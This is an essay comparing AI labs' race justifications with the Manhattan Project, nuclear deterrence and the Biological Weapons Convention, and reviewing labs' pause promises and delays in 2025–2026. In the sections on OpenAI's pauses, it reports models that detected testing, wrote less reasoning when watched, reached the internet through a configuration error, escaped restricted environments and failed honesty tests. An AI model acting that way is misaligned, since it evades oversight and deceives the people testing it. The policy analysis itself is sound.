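Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he recalled convincing himself that Hitler would use one unless the Allies had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on Germany.

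Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, described how this reason stopped holding. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he kept working because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces much of Rotblat's article as *Rotblat Account*.

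In November 1944, American investigators in newly captured Strasbourg read the papers of a leading German physicist and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

Rotblat wrote in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, so the Manhattan Project had almost no competitor for most of its existence. Its scientists couldn't have known that in 1942, and if they had wrongly assumed that Germany was far behind, Hitler might have had the only bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger".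 He regretted his 1939 letter because of what he learned afterwards, which doesn't make the letter unreasonable at the time.

But people who race because of a rival should keep checking on the rival. Groves's investigators didn't start work in Europe until late 1943, and they needed the army to capture German laboratories before they could be confident about how far the Germans had got. Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long, the Germans probably weren't about to finish. A leading AI lab can reason the same way, since it knows how many chips and engineers its own models needed and can roughly estimate how many its rivals have.

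### Why the work went on

Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and the scientists tested their first bomb ten weeks later. Rotblat had asked colleagues why they stayed, and most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all of these scientists were part of a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

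Curiosity and careers couldn't have justified starting to build the bomb. Ending the war with Japan was a more serious reason, but it was new, and it was a reason to use the bomb, which Rotblat had never intended. The scientists should have examined it as carefully as the original reason, including whether there was a less harmful way to end the war. That was hard to do by then because the bomb was nearly finished.

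The rivals that AI companies cite have changed too. OpenAI's founders worried about Google in 2015, and American labs now talk much more about China. Both worries may be justified, but a company can't use the first to justify the second.

Rotblat's case also shows that people who join a project may not share its leaders' reasons for running it. Groves did not intend to stop when Germany gave up its bomb project. Someone who joins an AI lab to keep a careless rival from winning should ask whether its leaders would slow down if that rival did.

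It is hard to tell from Rotblat's case how much a resignation can achieve, because he had to keep his reason secret. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusation, but the chief still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his colleagues never had to answer his argument. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and gave his reasons publicly, the company responded within days.

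Rotblat didn't claim to be wiser than those who stayed. Forty years later, he wrote that he wasn't a complete pacifist and couldn't guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. He thought it mattered most to keep such a situation from arising.

The scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had a better excuse for starting than any AI lab has, because their rival was Hitler and they were at war with him. They also had less reason to continue, since they had no shares in the bomb and no customers for it. Roosevelt could have ended the project with an order, whereas a lab that wants to stop has to answer to its investors. The bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so Rotblat could hope that the Allies would build it and never use it. A lab that fears losing control of its AI can't rely on leaving it unused, because the system may become dangerous during training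 or testing.

### From Bohr to Baruch

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was already worried in 1944 about a nuclear arms race between East and West, and he sometimes talked to Rotblat about it. Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping that early openness would make joint control possible. In September 1944 the two leaders decided to keep it secret.

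In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report calling for international control of nuclear energy. The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, adopted unanimously in January 1946, created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons (International Court of Justice, 1996). The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan, proposed an international authority to develop atomic energy. Countries would dispose of their bombs once they had agreed on an adequate system of control.

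Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The American plan would have required the Soviets to accept inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards, so the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

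Bohr's approach might have failed as well. Stalin had spies at Los Alamos and had already started a bomb program. But an offer to share control was more believable before the United States had a monopoly to protect. Similarly, rivals are more likely to believe an AI lab's offer to slow down if the lab makes the offer before it has a large lead.

Support for control can also weaken as more countries or companies start building. Rotblat helped run a British association of atomic scientists that campaigned for international control. When Britain decided to make its own bomb, the association's vice presidents who were close to the government blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons.

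### Permission with a condition

By the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and each said it needed them because the other had them. The *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, sent to the United Nations in 1982, addresses this defense. The pope judged that deterrence could still be morally acceptable, though only as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament". He called negotiation the only realistic response to the threat of war. He also warned that a search for balance easily turns into a search for superiority, because each side wants a margin of safety.

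The U.S. National Conference of Catholic Bishops turned his condition into more precise tests in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). A country could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using theirs, so it must not plan to win a nuclear war. It could have enough weapons to deter an attack but must not seek superiority. It had to judge every new weapon by whether the weapon made disarmament more or less likely.

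These tests suit AI labs fairly well. A lab that builds only because its rivals do should ask whether each new model makes an agreement more or less likely. It should also be content to stay close to the frontier instead of trying to extend its lead. Anthropic's reported comment that "you can't do safety from second place" sounds more like seeking superiority. Anthropic could reply that a lead in AI gives a careful lab time to do safety work, while a lead in warheads mostly frightens the other side. That is a good reply if the lab uses the time for that work.

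The bishops recommended that the United States take limited first steps, which would lapse if the Soviet Union didn't respond, rather than disarm alone. They cited 1963, when President Kennedy gave up further nuclear testing and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban a month later. They also acknowledged critics in their own ranks, who said that deterrence hadn't led to substantial disarmament and that some people might use even a conditional acceptance of it to support a buildup. The race justification carries the same danger, since a lab can easily treat it as permission to build and forget the duty to seek an agreement.

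### A duty to negotiate

Governments had already put a similar condition into law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. Article VI committed every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date". The American bishops wrote in 1983 that the superpowers had not kept this commitment.

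In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave an opinion on nuclear weapons at the General Assembly's request. The judges split seven to seven on whether using the weapons was generally illegal. The president's casting vote decided that it was, but the opinion left open the case of a state fighting for its survival. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The court explained that holding talks isn't enough to satisfy Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a result.

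People who disagree about whether labs may keep building dangerous AI in the meantime can therefore still agree that labs must seriously try to reach an agreement. But labs can't simply copy Article VI. States accepted it in a treaty, in return for other states' promises, and no AI company has signed anything comparable. A single lab also can't be responsible for reaching a result that depends on its rivals.

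A lab can still be responsible for negotiating in good faith. In its 1969 ruling on the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that negotiations aren't meaningful when a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. By that standard, a lab isn't negotiating meaningfully if it offers to pause only on terms it knows its rivals will refuse and never considers revising them.

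According to Ware's *The World Court and Nuclear Weapons*, the court's opinion was not binding, and the nuclear powers said their policies already complied with it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued Britain, India and Pakistan over their failure to negotiate. The court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether those countries had done their duty. The nuclear powers have thus largely judged their own compliance.

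### When the condition stays unmet

John Paul II didn't say how much disarmament he expected, or by when. In a 1988 message published by the Vatican, he told the United Nations that a balance of terror carried "a far too high risk level", but he didn't withdraw his permission. When the American bishops returned to the question in 1993, they found Catholics divided. The USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems from the Harvest of Justice* reports that some thought the permission still held because countries had made significant cuts, while others thought it had lapsed because the Soviet threat was over and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to give up their weapons entirely.

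Both had a point. The world has made a great deal of progress in reducing its nuclear stockpile, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the countries that still have warheads are modernizing them, which suggests that they don't regard deterrence as temporary. In 1998, 75 U.S. Catholic bishops reviewed the 1983 conditions, which had allowed deterrence only as an interim policy, and concluded that the nuclear powers no longer met them.

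Pope Francis (2017), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, went further and condemned the "very possession" of nuclear weapons. He mentioned the risk of accidental detonation, the continuing arms race and the failure of international law to keep new countries from getting them. Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reports that this extended the Church's position and that Francis had never firmly condemned possession before. At Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral and added, "We will be judged on this", according to Mississippi Catholic's *A world without nuclear weapons is possible, pope says in Japan* (2019).

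It took 35 years for a pope to say this, and time matters even if nothing else changes, because the risk accumulates. If deterrence carries a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the total risk is about 5% over five years and about 30% over 35. Someone could reasonably accept the smaller risk for the sake of a disarmament treaty and reject the larger one. A temporary permission should therefore have a review date, and preferably a reviewer who doesn't benefit from extending it.

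A lab should have much less time to negotiate limits than the nuclear powers took. A country can keep the same arsenal for years while it negotiates, but a lab that stays in the race keeps building more capable systems, so the yearly risk probably rises. The nuclear powers also pay heavily for their weapons, which gives them at least one selfish reason to want fewer, whereas AI companies earn money from the models they say they would rather build more slowly.

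Even after a permission ends, there may be reasons not to stop immediately. A country could accept Francis's judgment and still think it should disarm together with its rivals, because giving up its weapons immediately might invite an attack. Similarly, a lab whose justification had lapsed might need time to close dangerous projects safely, but it couldn't use that time to train a more capable model.

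### Giving up germ weapons alone

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would research only defenses, such as immunization, and the Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. Nixon (1969) said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He hoped to set an example, and he endorsed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then.

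Nixon also considered the possibility that an enemy would cheat. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) records his assurance that the decision wouldn't leave the country vulnerable to surprise, because intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programs.

The example seemed to work at first. Less than two and a half years later, on April 10, 1972, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

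The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organization that developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian research. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

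Opponents of an AI slowdown can use this history to argue that a rival will sign an agreement, break it for almost twenty years and get away with it. The Soviets may have had more reason to invest in germ weapons once the Americans had stopped. Nixon's example doesn't seem to have persuaded them to stop too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had given up their weapons.

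Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the United States was still better off. It avoided the risk of accidents and epidemics from its own weapons, and the Soviet Union never gained any obvious advantage from cheating. The best-known victims of the Soviet program were Soviet citizens. The convention also helped make germ weapons shameful enough that countries that wanted them had to hide them.

For either side, the strength of the comparison depends on how much the United States gave up when it renounced biological weapons. According to *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* (Power, 2003), Nixon privately thought they had little military use for his country. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. A company that gave up frontier AI would lose most of its business, and a country might lose a large military advantage.

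A country would also gain more from cheating if it could control the result. Biological weapons were of limited use partly because a disease can spread back to the country that releases it. If the main danger from AI is losing control of it, a country that cheats on an agreement mostly endangers itself along with everybody else, and the biological case supports restraint even without much trust. The case gives little support for restraint if the cheater could control its AI and use it to dominate other countries. It would then be hard to share Nixon's confidence that the United States could survive another country's cheating.

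A large AI project should be easier to find than a secret biological weapons program, because training a frontier model takes a huge data center that uses as much electricity as a city. The Soviet program Biopreparat could hide its weapons work among vaccine plants. But an outside observer can't tell whether a data center's computers are training a forbidden model or serving customers, much as a visitor to a Soviet vaccine plant couldn't easily tell what was growing in the tanks.

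## Promises to slow down, and what was done

AI companies have also promised restraint, and like the countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention, they have mostly checked their own compliance. How far anyone can rely on such a promise depends on what triggers it, who can tell when it has been triggered, what the company gives up by keeping it, and who can enforce it.

### Helping a rival finish

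OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

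OpenAI would lose most of its business if it kept this promise, but it alone decides whether the promise applies. It judges both the rival's values and the rival's chance of success, and the Charter names nobody who could overrule its judgment.

The promise also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI thinks that it and Anthropic each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. It can then say that Anthropic isn't going to get there first, and continue its own work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the age of AGI might be beginning, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Someone who thinks his own company is reaching AGI is unlikely to decide that he should help a competitor.

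### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

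Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The summary leaves out the conditions, and the promise to announce any change makes this clause easier to check than most. But the conditions still let the least careful lab lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If that lab's safeguards rate 2 out of 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still be more protective, and so could every other lab with the same rule. Each step might hardly raise the overall risk, just as each of Glover's bandits hardly reduced anyone's lunch.

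Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in stages. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it pledged to pause if its safety measures fell behind, with an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

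Anthropic's main reason was the race. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were moving ahead rapidly. The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that without government help, a single company couldn't meet some of the standards the old policy was leading toward, such as protecting a model from the best state hackers.

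This last reason is candid, but it describes the situation a promise to pause was meant for, since a company that could always meet its own safety standards would never have to stop. The new condition is easier to defend, because only a leader can gain time by stopping alone. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company may seldom conclude that it has a significant lead.

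### Slowing down if others do

In June 2026, a little over three months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic offered to slow down alongside other labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company argued the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and promised to "take actions" toward a credible way of doing so, without naming any. Westfield's *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) adds that labs would probably have to check on one another, so that a less scrupulous one couldn't keep working in secret.

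OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. By late July, both companies had endorsed the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". But Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

Tech Trenches' complaint that Anthropic never has to act on its offer assumes that some rival will refuse. But even two willing labs could keep their word forever without pausing, if each promises to pause once the other has paused. To avoid this, they have to agree on a date, or one of them has to pause first.

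Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, questions the common assumption that a company will more readily agree to pause if others do than to pause outright. He argues that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. He would prefer that one lab stop its frontier training runs, on terms that suit the way it already works, and move the people involved to alignment and product work. The lab would resume training if the others didn't follow.

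Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes telling careful labs to stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen and that such demands ruin the chances of surviving without one. Irving's proposal mostly avoids that objection because the careful lab would stop only temporarily. It would lose some ground, but everyone would learn whether its rivals had meant what they said.

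Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has set the hardest condition to meet. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. The question was hypothetical, so his answer did not commit Google to anything. Amodei said at the same meeting that if America stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. This was optimistic because OpenAI, Meta and xAI are also American competitors.

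### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

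OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but she is unhappy about how it ended. Outside testers had found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If she is right, the pause gave OpenAI time to improve security but didn't settle whether to release the model.

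OpenAI also said that it would slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control. Within three weeks, it stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on about September 20, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2.

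OpenAI used the 11-day pause in training to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between machines and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited. But it didn't announce that it had resumed training until October 23, so for three weeks the public couldn't know the pause was over. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

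OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, both during the pause, according to its own list of releases. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26. These releases broke no promise, because OpenAI had paused training and internal use of its most capable models, not sales of smaller ones, but they meant that customers had little reason to leave.

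OpenAI probably gave up more by cancelling the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the same decision. A company that only wanted to look careful could have delayed the launch by a few weeks and said less about why. But the Astra line continued, and Gray Swan later tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

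On November 30, Altman and Brockman promised more broadly that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise in steps as a company proved it could handle the risks of each step. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that they explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that labs calculate perplexity, the proposed measure, differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

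### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held Mythos back from general release from February to June 2026, its longest delay, before its leader, Amodei, had called on anyone to slow down. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lab that holds back a release loses sales, but its research slows less than if it halted training, because it can still use the model internally.

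The US government imposed some of the year's other delays. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These delays show that the government can hold back a model without a new law, but they are not evidence that the labs were willing to wait.

On October 26, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November. Tech Trenches interprets both announcements as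 referring to the same delay.

Anthropic says it is using the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company says it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. Smaller-scale research has continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay.

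*‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, because if everyone else keeps going, Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while the world gains very little time. Irving's proposal would at least have tested whether the others had to keep going. Anthropic tied the end of its delay to its own security and alignment work, not to whether OpenAI or Google also stopped.

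Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the news, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The company therefore had reason to repair its reputation as well as protect the model.

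Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei called its launch setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company had released updates to Mythos and Fable on November 9, so it began the pause with new versions to sell.

Of these measures, only Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is meant to recur. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei compares such waits to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the gap between that and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of commercial pressure.

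A lab can consistently do less alone than it would under a common rule, because a rule that binds every lab doesn't make any of them fall behind the others. But Anthropic could have taken a middle course and promised to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI did.

### Delays that nobody else can see

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It has not said that anyone will log which jobs use a new model during the 14 days. The company also decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. That line is often blurry, because better monitoring or cleaner training data can make a model more useful as well as safer.

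The author also compares the timing of Anthropic's warnings with that of its launches and fundraising. Its June statement, for instance, came three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. He admits he can't prove anyone planned the timing. Almost any warning from a company that launches something nearly every month will also fall close to a launch.

Competition gives companies a reason to deceive outsiders about safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

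Anthropic's best answer is to use outside evaluators. Amodei writes that evaluators have begun working inside the company, and someone with an employee's access could look up when a training run started and which jobs used which model. So far, evaluators have had less access than that. Mowshowitz reports that the labs are doing good by letting evaluators in but aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic could have METR confirm the dates and usage logs, which should expose far fewer secrets than checking how a model works.

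Investors can sue a company that lies in its prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But those lawsuits protect people who lose money on the shares, and they can't make a company extend a delay.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. A lab can also leave its strongest promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling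 Policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real".

Amodei mostly agrees with his critics about enforcement. In the essay announcing the delay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Representative Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams. A lab's past response to proposed binding rules is therefore better evidence of its intentions than another promise would be.

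### What the labs told lawmakers

The first serious test of these promises was California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that such rules should be federal and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. Google and Meta also objected. Musk backed it, though his company would have had to comply. Anthropic asked for amendments limiting the state's power to act before a disaster, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

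The companies' positions on regulation moved further apart in 2025. OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei argued in the New York Times against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI law, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favor strict AI rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

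Anthropic's record looks less clean after October 2026, when a bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would have let a judge stop a model only if the Commerce Department asked, and only to prevent an imminent disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above a billion dollars. Critics said the bill would also have overridden parts of SB 53. After they objected, the company said it would revise the language on state law, and in November Amodei wrote that any federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its position, but it did so only after outsiders had read the draft.

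OpenAI has also moved toward supporting regulation. Altman promised in 2015 to support it aggressively, but OpenAI then fought the first major bill. By September 2026, the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The change may well be sincere, coming after a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But supporting a national law in general is also easier than supporting a particular bill that might pass next month.

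Some people think the real offense is lobbying *for* rules. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that a market leader writes the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei answers, Lawfare reports, that laws such as SB 53 shield smaller companies because they apply fully only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this spares them the burden. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation, according to a UA.News summary, because capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public. The leaked bill shows that some of that argument has taken place in private.

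### Asking for a plain answer

Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, satirizes these arguments in a dialogue. One speaker proposes that America and China pause together and monitor each other. The other replies that America can't pause alone, and keeps saying so however often the first explains that nobody is suggesting it.

Mowshowitz therefore asked Amodei, on Alexander's behalf, whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. In November, Amodei had given three reasons against a pause. Only one of them, the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, is about rivals, and it no longer applies if they stop too. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause. If so, he thinks Amodei should say that and base his argument on AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely.

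In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI similarly mixed its reasons for building the technology. It said that it expected a much better world and that stopping the technology's creation would be risky and difficult. A rival can't tell from either reason whether OpenAI would accept a pause if somebody found a safe way to arrange one.

A lab leader's plain answer about whether he would support a joint pause could help even though it binds nobody. *Request to AGI organizations*, a public appeal from 2023, argued that such statements make coordination more likely because each lab learns what the others would support. If five leaders would all welcome a joint pause, but each believes the other four would refuse, none of them will propose it. And if one of them says he would refuse even if everyone else joined, legislators will know that China isn't his real objection.

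Some people have stated their positions clearly. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023), "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", but added that he was less sure about a partial pause. Hassabis's answer at Davos was shorter and nearly as clear.

The word "indefinite" makes the request unnecessarily hard to answer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he might welcome a two-year pause that everyone joined but reject one with no end date. A leader could fairly ask who would decide when an indefinite pause ended. A leader could also address both kinds of pause by stating the longest universal pause they would want and the conditions for resuming training.

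The table sets out the main promises and delays.

| Promise or act | What triggers it | Who can tell | What it costs | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is about to reach AGI first | OpenAI | Most of its business | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2026 | Safety measures fall behind its models | Mainly Anthropic | Its place in the race | Only Anthropic |
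| OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without them | The public, if OpenAI announces it | Nothing, since it permits doing less | Perhaps California |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | No pause without a significant lead | Anthropic | Part of its lead | Only Anthropic |
| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Others near the frontier verifiably slow down | Everyone, once verification exists | Little, since rivals slow down too | Nobody yet |
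| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Security incidents | The public, partly and late | About 25 days of some training | Only OpenAI |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | OpenAI, then the press | A flagship launch | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Its own standards not yet met | Anthropic | Part of its lead | Investors, if the prospectus was false |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Each model that advances the frontier | Evaluators, if Anthropic lets them check | Up to two weeks per model | Only Anthropic |

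## What coordination would require, and what has been tried

Premise 4 of the race justification is that no safer alternative to racing is available. A lab can't establish this just by pointing out that nobody has agreed to slow down yet. An alternative may be missing because it can't work, because someone is blocking it, or because nobody has seriously tried it.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They thought the means of slowing down together didn't exist yet, and they wanted the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". According to The Decoder, they wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it, and every company and country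 is under pressure not to slow down alone.

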